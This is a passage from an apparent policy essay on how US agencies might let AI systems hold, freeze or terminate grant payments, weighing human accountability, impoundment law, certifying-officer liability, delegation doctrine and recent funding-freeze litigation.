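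Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, argues that language models are tools and that agencies go wrong when they treat them as sources of authority. The essay responds to a court ruling on the cancelled humanities grants, which rejected the government's attempt to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers. Ascher would let agencies use a model only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully check its work, and thinks a task may be unsuitable for a model if they can't. An official can check the roofing mismatch by opening the contract, but has no such document for checking a model's conclusion that a whole program no longer serves the public.

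Supporters of autonomy can answer that the law could name a responsible person, as Albania's decree did with its prime minister. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that this takes some work. Current technical standards can show that an AI agent had permission to enter a system, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They would close this "legal attribution gap" by registering each agent to an identified legal person and checking its acts, as it runs, against the legal terms that govern it. Investigators would then know who was responsible for the agent, even though nobody had approved each act. The design still needs testing in practice.

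Naming a responsible official on a register is more useful for some decisions than for others. An official responsible for 10,000 automated holds could explain why the agency bought the software, what limits it set and what happened when complaints rose, but would have to read the log to explain any particular hold. That may be enough for a $9,000 hold, since ministers aren't expected to remember individual invoices. But when a decision closes treatment centers, Congress can reasonably expect the person responsible to have known the consequences and chosen them.

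Human procedures can hide who is responsible too. An applicant waiting on the HHS review of funding notices could struggle to learn which office was holding a grant. Requiring a person to decide solves this problem only if the rule specifies which official must do it.

### Officials who can refuse

Stopping public spending normally takes several people, any of whom can refuse. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists what helps federal employees resist an unlawful order: the law protects them from punishment for refusing, a later administration might prosecute them for obeying, and they have their own moral and political commitments. AI systems would have none of these incentives by default, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to optimize them for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. AI systems also wouldn't leak to the press,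 and they could finish acting before a court could intervene.

Two refusals in early 2025, neither involving AI, show how this check works and how limited it can be. On January 24, President Trump's appointees at the Treasury asked David Lebryk, the career official then running the department, to pause payments by USAID, the foreign aid agency. Polantz and Mattingly reported in *Musk associates sought to use critical Treasury payment system to shut down* that Lebryk doubted the Treasury had legal authority to stop a payment another agency had certified. He suggested that the State Department rescind the payments itself, and mentioned personal liability. Tom Krause, the top DOGE staffer at the Treasury, replied that Lebryk might also be liable for refusing.

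Lebryk left government the following week. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Cohen cites reports that the Treasury secretary had placed him on leave for resisting DOGE's access to the payment system. By then his objection had already lost much of its effect. *Affidavit of Vona Robinson* (Robinson, 2025) states that Treasury leaders approved a process around January 26 to flag USAID payments for the State Department. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Treasury Update* reports that officials then held several payments, which the State Department later cleared, and rejected one outright. Still, the State Department's review was closer to what Lebryk had proposed than a stop ordered by the Treasury alone.

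Three weeks later Denise Cheung, who headed the criminal division of the US attorney's office in Washington, refused to order a bank to freeze environmental grant money. *Read the resignation letter by Denise Cheung, a veteran D.C. federal prosecutor* (The Washington Post, 2025) contains her account. Cheung had helped the FBI prepare a letter recommending a 30-day freeze. After the FBI sent it, her superior, Ed Martin, wanted a second letter, under his name and hers, ordering the bank to release nothing. Cheung answered that the evidence didn't support such an order and that she lacked the authority to give it, and Martin asked for her resignation. Grant recipients lost access to their money anyway, perhaps because the FBI's weaker letter was enough.

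Both officials lost their jobs without fully protecting the payments. But their superiors had to argue with them, and within weeks the public learned what the appointees had asked for. If software had controlled the payment queue, the same appointees might have needed only to change a setting, and there would have been no skeptical email or resignation letter to make public.

Supporters of AI reasonably reply that software has no pension to lose, so it might refuse unlawful instructions more reliably than a frightened employee. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could build systems that automatically obey court orders or report abuses to Congress. Rozenshtein cautions that developers still need to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. Ascher says language models have been bad at resisting malign instructions, but that judgment rests largely on how ChatGPT was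 used in early 2025, and newer models may do better.

The more lasting problem is who controls the software. Krause could threaten Lebryk but couldn't reprogram him, whereas people who give an AI system an unlawful instruction may also be able to rewrite its rules or replace it with a more compliant one, and outsiders might never find out. Software that refuses unlawful instructions is therefore a reliable check only if Congress, a court or an independent auditor can see and block such changes. An agency could then use it alongside officials who can refuse.

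A drawback of this check is that officials can also obstruct lawful orders. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department attorney, notes that career staff can delay directives or misread guidance, and asks whether such friction may be "a feature, not a bug". Someone who voted for a president to cut spending by lawful means could fairly disagree. The argument supports letting officials refuse orders they believe are illegal, but not letting them stall policies they dislike.

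### Which arguments apply to a routine hold

Two of these arguments apply to a routine payment hold: the recipient needs reasons from someone who can release the money, and somebody must be responsible for the system. Neither makes it essential for an official to approve the hold in advance, if the agency names one who responds quickly. The argument about ranking purposes doesn't apply, because the software only compares an invoice with a contract whose purpose Congress and HUD have already approved.

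All four apply to a program freeze and a termination on policy grounds. Terminating a grant for proven fraud is different because it doesn't require ranking public purposes. The recipient still needs a chance to answer the accusation before the decision takes effect, because an appeal may come too late.

An official's ability to refuse matters little for one $9,000 hold, but many holds can amount to a freeze. The Treasury appointees asked only for a temporary pause in processing USAID payments while others reviewed them. If an agency lets software hold payments without human approval, a new criterion could stop a whole program overnight without anyone ordering a freeze. An official could refuse only if the agency required approval for any instruction that stopped payments to many recipients for the same reason.

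## The case for varying human authority with the kind of decision

Supporters of a third view would let software act alone on some spending decisions and bar it from even recommending others. A compromise between the first two views might instead put every decision at level 4, where an official has until noon to object. That would waste the official's time when a payment is about to go to a dead person, and give far too little protection when a state is about to lose its child-care money.

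Supporters of varying human authority mainly argue that a single rule for all spending decisions would be too strict for some or too loose for others. Checking an invoice requires accuracy, while ending a program requires someone who answers to voters.

Another argument for varying human authority is that officials have limited attention. According to Blycha and colleagues, AI agents already act too fast and too often for any accountable official to review each act. An official who has to approve 500 payment holds in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and no time left to study a proposed freeze. Governments already ration attention by letting junior contracting officers sign small contracts and reserving large ones for senior staff.

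### Three types of decision

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the fullest legal version of this view. It divides the work of government agencies into three types. The paper covers regulation and benefits more than grants, but the types fit spending fairly well.

Type 1 is high-volume, low-discretion adjudication. An official compares the facts of a case with criteria set in advance, such as whether an applicant's illness meets the legal definition of disability. AI can process the applications, flag unusual ones and write a personal explanation of each refusal. The agency can then sample the results to estimate how often the system is wrong, and for whom. The roofing invoice is a Type 1 case. Caputo mostly describes AI as assisting with such decisions, but would have agencies record whether a person reviews every output, only flagged cases or none. The scheme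 therefore allows for level 5.

Type 2 is technical rulemaking, which combines scientific evidence, predictions and policy judgments. One recent revision of a US air pollution standard took three years to change a single number, and the agency had to process 700,000 public comments. AI can summarize the evidence, model the effects of different options and explain technical findings in plain language, while people keep the final judgment. The closest match in spending is CMS's extrapolation from a sample of Minnesota's Medicaid claims. Software could calculate the uncertainty in the resulting figure, but officials would have to decide how much is acceptable before a state loses money.

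Type 3 decisions are choices between values, on which people disagree even when they accept the same facts. Caputo thinks AI should not make these decisions and should instead help people understand them by setting out the tradeoffs and showing who would gain and lose. If that is right, even level 2 software that recommends freezing a program does too much.

Caputo's main worry about the last type is "values laundering", or hiding a choice of values behind a technical result. Suppose an agency scores its programs out of 100 on money saved and on people served. Opioid treatment gets 40 for savings and 90 for people, while flood defenses get 80 and 30. If savings count for 70% of the total score, flood defenses get 65 and treatment gets 55. If people served count for 70%, treatment gets 75 and flood defenses get 45. The arithmetic is correct both times, so whoever chose the weights made the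 decision. An official who announces only that "the model ranked treatment lower" has hidden that choice, perhaps without noticing it. Human experts can do the same, and Caputo notes that scholars have made this complaint about scientific advice to governments.

Even a routine check involves this kind of choice, because someone has to decide how many legitimate payments to delay to catch one bad one. Caputo would make agencies explain on the record how they set such values, including the error rates they tolerate. An official would decide in public beforehand whether a $50 mismatch justifies a hold, and software could then decide whether the roofer's invoice exceeds the contract.

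### Lessons from delegating to agencies

Congress has long given power to agencies that know more than it does and may not share its aims. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from that experience for handing decisions to AI. Its examples concern the governance of AI itself, such as how companies test their models for danger, but most of the lessons apply to public money too. Caputo describes the analysis as preliminary.

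One approach is to limit what anyone may delegate. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must speak very clearly when it delegates a question of major importance. Some matters may be unsuitable for delegation altogether. Telling software to hold payments that exceed the contract amount would give it a usable principle, but if it were told to hold wasteful payments, it would have to work out what counts as waste.

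Agencies must also give their true reasons and not invent plausible ones afterward. This is hard for a language model, which can write a convincing explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer. Caputo's later article proposes that explanations should cite specific documents that someone can check. For the roof repair, the hold notice would have to name the invoice and the contract clause.

Set procedures help overseers who can't judge a decision's substance. A judge may know nothing about roofing but can see whether an agency considered all the documents it had. Public participation can improve the rules, because the people affected often know things the agency doesn't. If HHS published a draft of its checks on payments, a clinic might point out that its laboratory bills quarterly, so the clinic's monthly invoices will never match its draws.

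The paper also suggests something close to a spending rule, under which an AI company could let AI divide up its safety-testing resources as long as the AI explains its choices and a person signs off on "huge shifts".

### What should raise the level of human authority

In this view, discretion matters most because it determines whether software is applying a rule or inventing one. One test is whether two officials with opposite politics would give the same answer from the same file. They probably would for the roofing invoice, but probably wouldn't have for the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program grants. South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) reports that HHS canceled 53 of the program's 67 grants in June 2026 because they did not fit the agency's priorities.

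The sum at stake and the number of people affected also matter. Caputo would have a central office review AI systems that affect large numbers of people or strongly influence high-stakes decisions. But the size of the sum alone is a poor guide, since the Medicaid formula allocates billions of dollars with almost no discretion, while a $9,000 hold can stop a small charity from making payroll. An agency would do better to compare the sum with the recipient's budget than with its own.

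Decisions that are hard to reverse need more human authority beforehand. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models how communities could govern AI agents, bases an agent's suitability on features such as reversible effects and results that people can verify, not on the field it works in. Grant terminations are often hard to reverse. The judge in the teen pregnancy case blocked HHS's new grant conditions but did not restore the grantees' canceled funding, because that question probably belonged to a different court (Langreo, 2026, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*).

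The last feature is political content, meaning a choice between values. Canada's impact levels and the US category of "high-impact" AI also sort uses of AI by their consequences, but neither settles how to combine these five features. It makes more sense to set the level of human authority by whichever feature requires the most than to average them, because a small amount of money doesn't make a political choice less political.

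### Four decisions, from a single payment to a state's funding

The table applies this view to four decisions. It isn't a published standard, and the time limits are only illustrations.

| Decision | Who decides | Within what time | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a person listed as dead | Software holds it alone | At once | An official answers within one working day and can release the money |
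| Hold on part of a clinic's monthly draw | Software starts the hold, and a grants officer must confirm it | The hold ends after two working days unless confirmed | A second official decides within five working days |
| Termination of a research grant | A named senior official | At least 30 days' notice | Someone outside the program office decides before the money stops |
| Freeze on a state's child-care money | The health secretary | After notice and a hearing | A court can rule before the freeze begins |

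Suppose an AI system holds a $1,900 benefit payment because official records list the recipient as dead. The rule leaves no discretion, the decision concerns one person, and the money may be hard to recover if it is paid and a relative spends it. An official asked to approve the hold would look at the same death record and almost always agree. But the record could be wrong, and a living person might then miss the rent. That person needs someone who answers the phone and can pay the next day, and requiring prior approval wouldn't provide that.

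The clinic asks for $60,000 but has no invoice for $12,000 of it. Software sends $48,000 immediately and places a hold on the remaining $12,000. If no grants officer confirms the hold within two working days, the software releases the money. The agency can take this risk because the clinic will ask for more money next month, and the agency can deduct any overpayment then. It can't recover a payment to the dead person that way. The hold therefore starts at level 5 but needs an official's approval to continue. If the disputed amount were large enough to threaten the clinic's payroll, an officer would have to approve the hold before it began.

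The research grant is three years into a five-year project. Software could list late reports, missed milestones and unspent money, but deciding whether the work is still worth funding takes judgment. A team that loses its staff may be unable to restart an experiment. The official should sign the letter, give reasons and wait for a reply. If the agency suspects theft, it can hold particular draws while the termination case goes on, under the same rules that apply to the clinic's draws.

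The law already requires much of this for the state's child-care money. The U.S. Code's *section 9858g* requires the health secretary to give a state reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing before finding that it has substantially failed to comply. AI could help both sides prepare by showing which providers' claims look false and how many families would lose care. Meanwhile, the state could hold payments to the suspect providers, so it could act on known fraud without having to wait for the hearing.

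### When an agency calls a policy choice a fraud check

This approach depends on classifying each decision correctly. If fraud checks need less approval than policy choices, officials will be tempted to describe policy choices as fraud checks.

Something like this may have happened with child-care money in January 2026, when HHS announced a freeze on about $10 billion for five states led by Democrats (California, Colorado, Illinois, Minnesota and New York). CNN's *Trump administration ends attempt to freeze $10B in federal funds* (2026) reports that nearly $2.4 billion of it was for child care and most of the rest was cash assistance. The letters to California cited "potential for extensive and systemic fraud" but gave no evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge blocks Trump administration's freeze of $10 billion in child-care funds* (2026). A complaint from Democracy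 Forward (2026), a legal group representing opponents of the freeze, quotes HHS as saying that these states were "where our highest suspicion is".

The argument over motive continued in court at a hearing covered in Courthouse News' *California judge issues injunction blocking feds from freezing $10 billion*. Judge Trina Thompson asked for objective evidence of fraud, and the government's lawyer replied that he could rely only on the record. He argued that the government had a duty to prevent fraud and that the five states had only potential fraud in common. The opposing lawyer said the states' common trait was voting for Democrats, and called the policy "freeze first, then prove later". Thompson found that the government had probably skipped the required legal process and had too little evidence. According to Colorado Politics' *Trump administration ends freeze on $10 billion in child care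 subsidies* (2026), HHS withdrew the freeze in July, but the states asked the court in New York to keep their case open because the department could impose it again.

Supporters of the middle view can reply that they can classify the order by what it does, without proving anyone's motive. A fraud check covers only the payments it names and ends when the recipient shows that they were proper. The January letters stopped money for whole programs, including money for families and providers whom nobody had accused. The letters therefore imposed a freeze, even if every official involved sincerely believed there was fraud, and a freeze requires the secretary's involvement and a hearing.

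This reply works only if someone outside the agency can check the label. Caputo's proposed record for each AI system would help, because it would state what the system decides, who can change it and who is responsible for it. People could challenge the record in court, but a court usually acts after the money has stopped.

### When small holds add up to a freeze

A harder problem arises when the holds are all correctly categorized but together cut off a program that no official decided to freeze.

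The child-care dispute shows how a check on individual payments can do this, even without AI. News From The States reported that Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, applied Defend the Spend to every payment nationwide from the department's Administration for Children and Families and required a receipt or photo with each justification. HHS later told the five states that it had also used the system as the "mechanism" to restrict their draws, according to a letter quoted in TAG24's *HHS reverses freeze on billions in funding for Democratic-led states*.

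Such a freeze can be hard to see. The Independent's *Judge says Trump administration can't block child care, other program money* reports that, at the first court hearing, a lawyer for the states said money to at least four of them had already been delayed, while the government's lawyer understood that payments had not stopped. The ACLU (2026) and other groups asked HHS in March for records about its tightened payment checks and later sued to get them. In a separate case over cuts to four of the states, *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) notes that no official memo ordered agencies to withhold the states' money, so the evidence for such a policy was circumstantial.

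Even if each recipient's payment is delayed only briefly, the total held can be large. The main federal child-care fund had about $12.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. If software held every payment for one week, roughly $240 million would be waiting at any given time.

The best reply is to count the holds together. An agency could set a limit in advance, such as 5% of a program's payments in a week or 10% of any one state's. When holds pass the limit, the software would have to stop adding new ones until a senior official took responsibility for continuing. Requiring approval for broad instructions wouldn't be enough, since holds can also multiply after a software update or a change in how recipients file their invoices. The limit has to cover holds made for any reason, or an agency could stay under it by dividing a freeze among ten rules. The agency should publish both the limit and the weekly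 count.

Caputo proposes a legal rule that would support this. If an update to an AI system significantly changes its outcomes, its reasoning or the people it affects, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects, because it has in practice changed the rule. A sudden rise in holds on one state's draws would be good evidence of such a change. A real wave of fraud would also trigger the limit, but a senior official ought to be involved in that case anyway.

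### When thresholds cause delay

People who favor more autonomy have the opposite complaint. Varying human authority with the decision means that larger sums need more senior approval, which takes longer, yet an hour's delay costs the most when the fraud is large. Software might stop a false $2,000 claim in seconds but have to wait until Monday for permission to stop a false $2 million claim.

Pausing money and withholding it should be separate powers. Software could pause the $2 million claim immediately for a day or two while a senior official decides whether, and for how long, to keep holding it. Software must not be able to renew the pause; otherwise it could withhold the money indefinitely through repeated two-day holds. Even a short pause of a whole program should require signs of a large fraud in progress.

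Fixed categories may also become outdated. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers according to their intended use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this approach assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that it fails for agents that plan and adapt. This is a serious objection to approving software once as "low risk", but it is less of a problem if the categories apply to decisions. The same agent could then hold a $12,000 draw on its own but would need an official's approval to end a grant, however it arrived at that plan. The payment system would have to enforce those limits rather than rely on the agent to respect them.

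Somebody still has to watch the system every day, and agencies may not be ready for that. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials at German federal, state and local agencies. They found that compliance teams usually reviewed a digital project at set points, such as its launch, and seldom afterward. Some project staff narrowed their plans before showing them to those teams. The researchers conclude that agents need continuous oversight, much of it from the departments that use them, where staff already have heavy workloads. Six interviews in one country can't show how common these problems are, but HUD, with its smaller workforce, might face them too.

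A staff shortage is one more reason to make the hold on the clinic's payment expire. If the agency has nobody to look into the missing invoice within two days, the clinic gets its $12,000, and the agency bears the consequences of being understaffed.

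## What the law says about who may withhold public money

An agency can give software only the powers the agency already has, and US law gives the executive little power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. An AI system's decision to stop a payment could therefore be unlawful because the agency had no power to stop the money, or because it had the power but no right to pass it to a program. Human approval might fix the second problem, but it can't give the agency a power it lacks.

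Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected on these grounds after White House officials canceled about $810 million in congressionally approved spending in September 2026. NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026) quotes her as saying that OMB "does not get to decide which programs are worth funding". A model acting on behalf of OMB's director would have no more legal authority to make that choice than the director has.

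### What the Impoundment Control Act allows

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after President Nixon repeatedly refused to spend money on programs he disliked. GAO's *Application of Impoundment Control Act to Availability of Funds for Grants* (2025) explains that an appropriation is a law like any other, and that the Constitution gives the president no power of his own to withhold the money. The Act gives him two limited ways to do so.

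A deferral withholds money temporarily. The president may use one to provide for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law specifically allows it. Disagreement with a program is not a permitted reason. A rescission cancels the money permanently, and only Congress can enact one. The president may propose one and withhold the money for up to 45 days while Congress considers the request.

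The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains that only days of continuous congressional session count toward the 45-day limit, and that senators can't filibuster a rescission bill. Congress approved roughly $9 billion in rescissions this way in 2025. If Congress doesn't approve a rescission within that limit, the administration has to release the money.

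Agencies may also spend late for ordinary reasons, such as a slow review of applications. GAO calls this a "programmatic delay" and does not count it as an impoundment.

| | Permitted reason | Notice to Congress | What must happen to the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Contingencies, savings, or a specific law | A special message giving the amount and detailed reasons | The agency must obligate it before it expires |
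| Proposed rescission | Any, including ending a program | The same | The administration must release it unless Congress cancels it within 45 days |
| Programmatic delay | Reasonable steps to run the program make the delay unavoidable | None | The agency must still intend to spend it |

Most uses of AI to check invoices would fall in the last row, and so might some politically motivated reviews. In 2017 the Energy Department delayed new awards from ARPA-E, its advanced research agency, to see whether they matched the new administration's priorities. Officials reviewed the awards on a rolling basis from May to September and approved nearly all of them, and GAO found no violation. An AI screen that finished the same review in a week would be easier to defend, as long as the agency then released the money.

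The Act sets no pace for spending within the year, so GAO looks for evidence that an agency intended to withhold the money. Intent is hard to establish when many small holds by software add up to a freeze that no one planned. At first, such a freeze might be a programmatic delay. But GAO says that the deferral rules bind department heads and "any officer or employee", and that a department head's inaction can be an impoundment if the head intends not to spend the money. An official who reads the weekly total of holds and leaves the software running gives GAO evidence of that intent.

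Software might make intent easier to prove. If an agency tells it to hold every grant that conflicts with the president's agenda, that instruction is a written record of why the money stopped, as long as the agency keeps it and lets investigators see it.

### GAO's decision on the National Institutes of Health

On August 5, 2025, GAO concluded in decision B-337203 that NIH had gone beyond delaying funds and had impounded them. NIH spends most of its money on research grants, and the law requires two rounds of peer review before it awards one. NIH must announce the review meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 15 days ahead.

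On January 21, 2025, the acting health secretary told the department's agencies to send nothing to the Federal Register until a presidential appointee had approved it. NIH published no notices of grant review meetings from January 22 to March 3, so it could award few new grants. NIH was also carrying out executive orders against "equity-related" funding and what the president called gender ideology. Between February and June, it terminated more than 1,800 existing grants.

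NIH obligated about $12.8 billion in those five months, compared with $20.6 billion in the same months of 2024. HHS answered that the pause was over and NIH had caught up. It said NIH had scheduled or held 837 peer review meetings since late March, 186 more than in the same period a year earlier. HHS gave GAO no current spending figures. When GAO asked for the schedules that release NIH's money, HHS replied that OMB had them.

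GAO compared these facts with the ARPA-E review, where the Energy Department had delayed its awards but eventually made them. NIH had instead eliminated obligations by terminating grants it had already awarded. New awards also stayed below the previous year's level every month through June, even after the meetings resumed. The president had sent Congress no special message, and the executive has the burden of justifying a withholding. GAO therefore found that NIH had violated the Act by withholding money. It did not decide whether NIH had the power to terminate the grants or take a position on the policies behind the cuts.

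The finding is more convincing for the terminations than for the paused meetings. NIH could still have spent the money in the nearly two months left in the fiscal year, and a busy schedule of meetings is some evidence that it meant to. But HHS could have supported its case with spending figures and didn't.

People ordered these cuts, and GAO's decision doesn't mention AI. But the case shows that an agency can withhold billions without rejecting a single application. HHS kept NIH from awarding grants by blocking a routine notice early in the process. The AI word screen that HHS now applies to funding notices comes at a similarly early point. If it held back enough notices for long enough, the department could face the same finding, even if an official approved every grant that reached the end of the process.

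### The courts and the pocket rescission

GAO can't order an agency to spend money, but the Act lets GAO's head, the comptroller general, sue if the administration doesn't release the money after the 45 days. Recipients who bring their own cases have had mixed results. Later in August 2025, in *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, the Supreme Court let NIH's grant terminations stand while the case continued. A narrow majority thought claims over terminated grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government.

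The next dispute was over a "pocket rescission", in which the president proposes a rescission so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. In August 2025 President Trump proposed canceling $4.9 billion in foreign aid this way, the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years. Aid groups sued, and on September 26 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding more than $4 billion. According to CBS News, the justices said the government had made "a sufficient showing" that the Act barred the groups' suit, but stressed that this was a preliminary view.

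Public Citizen (2025), an advocacy group whose lawyers represented the aid groups, called the order an invitation to continue illegal impoundments. Its summary quotes Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote in dissent that having to spend money the president dislikes is "just the price of living under a Constitution" that gives Congress power over spending. The order may have less force in domestic cases because the president's authority over foreign affairs weighed heavily in it, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*.

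The $810 million cancellation of September 2026 will test that, because it covers domestic programs. President Trump announced it with five days left in the fiscal year and the House out of session until after the election. GAO called it illegal four days later. According to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026), the administration's position is that it can cancel the money just by sending Congress a message within 45 days of the end of the fiscal year. Several states, education grant recipients and housing groups have sued.

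The administration's best argument is that the Act doesn't directly address a proposal made with fewer than 45 days left before the funds expire. The Cato Institute acknowledges this gap and thinks the canceled programs were wasteful, but it calls such late proposals improper and wants Congress to stop them. GAO's reading is better, because if a late proposal could cancel an appropriation, the president could repeal part of a law by waiting until Congress had gone home.

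No court has definitively settled who may withhold public money. Judge Jia Cobb suspended the September 30 deadline for nearly $56 million in housing counseling grants so that the money wouldn't lapse before she could rule (Hood-Nuño, 2026, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*).

In March 2026 a federal appeals court mostly upheld an order against the administration's broad freeze on federal assistance (Konnath, *1st Circ. Affirms Block Of Trump's 'Unprecedented' Aid Freeze*, 2026). In November the administration asked the Supreme Court to let it cut $16 billion in climate grants (Associated Press, *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*, 2026). Denise Cheung had refused to order a bank to freeze money from the same grant program.

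The timing of an AI system's hold on funds matters as much as the case law. A housing authority's $9,000 can remain available after a hold that runs past September 30, because HUD has already obligated it and agencies generally have five more years to pay such bills. Money an agency hasn't yet obligated can expire that night. An automatic hold that is harmless in March could therefore cancel a grant competition in late September, and a recipient might find that only the comptroller general can sue under the Act. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes a wider problem in this field of law, which accepts very broad grants of power to the executive and is often exempt from judicial review.

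### The official who is liable for a wrong payment

The law does require a person to certify payments at the end of the process. Under Title 31 of the US Code, the Treasury may pay an agency's bill only if the agency's head, or an officer or employee with the head's written authorization, has certified it. The certifying officer is responsible for the facts, the arithmetic and the legality of the payment, and must personally repay the government for any illegal or incorrect payment.

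If HUD's certifying officer approved the full $40,000 for the roof, they could owe the government $9,000. GAO can excuse officers who relied on official records and couldn't have found the error with reasonable diligence. It can also excuse some good-faith payments for which the government received value. An officer with doubts may ask GAO for a ruling before certifying.

These rules are written for certifying officers who can become suspicious, make inquiries and lose money if they are careless. A program could be built to do the first two, but it has no salary or savings to lose. Letting it certify payments would remove the personal risk the system relies on, unless a human officer remained liable for its work.

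The law doesn't require that officer to examine every voucher, however. Title 31 lets agencies audit vouchers by statistical sample and protects officers who follow the sampling procedure in good faith. This is a useful precedent for supporters of autonomy, since a person could likewise answer for a tested method of checking payments without seeing each one.

Certifying officers' liability is less helpful as a precedent for stopping money, because it mainly covers wrongful payments. An officer who wrongly pays $9,000 may have to repay it, but no rule in Title 31 makes an officer who wrongly withholds $9,000 compensate the housing authority. An agency that designed software to protect its certifying officers would want it to hold any doubtful payment. The agency would need some other penalty for wrongful holds, such as publishing a count of them.

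### Whether an "officer" can be a program

Statutes usually give spending powers to a secretary, who can't exercise them all personally and delegates most to staff. HUD's governing law, for example, lets the secretary delegate functions to "officers and employees of the Department". In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court in Washington explained that courts usually presume an agency head may delegate to subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has clearly authorized it. Outsiders may still collect facts and give advice.

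Software is neither a subordinate official nor an outside organization. The civil service laws define officers and employees as individuals, which counts against treating software as an employee. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an AI system couldn't be an inventor because "individual" in patent law means a human being. Neither that patent case nor *U.S. Telecom*, which concerned telephone networks, settles who may stop a grant, but together they make it unlikely that a court would read "Secretary" or "officer" to include a program.

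The best answer to this is that software can carry out a decision an official has already made without being a delegate. The Treasury already reduces federal payments automatically to collect debts that people owe the government. Congress ordered the deductions, and an agency must certify each debt before the computer matches names and subtracts the money. By the same reasoning, if a HUD secretary ordered a hold on any amount above the contract price, the secretary would have made the decision in advance, and the software would only carry it out.

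The strength of this argument depends on how specific the instruction is. If the order is only to hold wasteful payments, the model has to decide which payments are wasteful, a judgment the secretary would otherwise make.

Some limits that Congress wrote for people might not apply to AI software. The law on Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main federal cash welfare program, forbids any federal "officer or employee" to enforce its requirements against states except as the law expressly provides. Someone could argue that this ban doesn't cover software, which is neither an officer nor an employee. A court would probably reject that argument, because people decided to install the software and can turn it off.

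Requiring an official to approve an AI's decision before it takes effect removes much of the delegation problem, but only if that official has the legal power to decide. A court ruled that DOGE lacked statutory authority to end the humanities grants, so its staff couldn't have made those terminations lawful by checking ChatGPT's answers more carefully.

Under the law, an official who has the power to withhold money should give some thought to using it. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", which meant considering the evidence. Subordinates could sift and analyze the evidence first, and an AI summary might serve the same purpose. But when the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that judges shouldn't probe how a secretary had reached a decision. An official who approved 500 holds without reading them would violate the principle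 of the 1936 ruling, but the 1941 ruling would make the violation hard to prove.

### How Australia makes a computer's decision the official's own

Australian statutes allow computer programs to make some government decisions. The Social Security (Administration) Act lets the head of the responsible department arrange for programs under that official's control to make decisions under social security law. The Act treats these decisions as the official's own. The Migration Act has a similar provision for the immigration minister, who can also replace certain computer-made decisions with ones more favorable to the applicant.

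This approach settles who had the authority and whose decision a person can appeal, but it doesn't ensure that anyone had a good reason for the decision. It also doesn't make an unlawful rule lawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, calculated debts by a method the government later conceded had no proper legal basis. It is also unclear how well the words "under the Secretary's control" fit a language model that may answer the same question differently at different times.

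*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a provision. In December 2014 the tax office wrote to Pintarich that he could settle his tax debt by paying about A$839,000, including the interest charge, by the end of January. He paid on time, but the tax office later demanded more interest. An official had typed details into a system that generated the letter from a template, and hadn't read the letter before it went out.

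Two of the three Federal Court judges ruled for the tax office. In their view, a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. No official had concluded that Pintarich should be excused from paying the interest, so the tax office had made no decision that bound it. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt as technology changed how governments make them.

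The ruling let a government agency disown what its own computer had sent. Private companies may find this harder. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The majority's reasoning is even more troubling when applied to a payment hold. If software stopped a benefit and no official had thought about it, the agency might argue that the recipient, still without the money, had no decision to appeal.

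That argument would be weaker in the United States, where courts look at whether an agency's action is final and has legal consequences. Kerr's approach is also fairer, because the person who receives a letter can't know what happened inside the office that sent it. An agency that uses software to act for it should have to accept the results as its own. Congress could require this with a law like Australia's, but a computer's decision would then be subject to the same limits as the secretary's, including those of the Impoundment Control Act.

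### The child-care freeze

The five-state freeze on child-care money and cash assistance shows how these rules work together. Public accounts attribute the freeze to people, not AI. On December 30, 2025, Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, announced that HHS had frozen child-care payments to Minnesota. Letters dated January 5 and 6 from HHS and its Administration for Children and Families, headed by Assistant Secretary Alex Adams, extended the restrictions to five states and three programs.

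Besides fraud, HHS cited suspected payments to people in the country illegally. The Independent reported that HHS also demanded extensive records, including the names and Social Security numbers of everyone who had received benefits from some of the programs since 2022. The government's explanation for its actions changed over time, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Feds can't withhold social service funds from 5 Democratic states*.

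HHS had some power to withhold this money, but it acted before giving the states the notice and hearing that the child-care law requires. The states sued on January 8, and the next day Judge Arun Subramanian blocked the freeze for 14 days without deciding whether it was legal. Judge Vernon Broderick replaced that order with a longer-lasting injunction on February 6.

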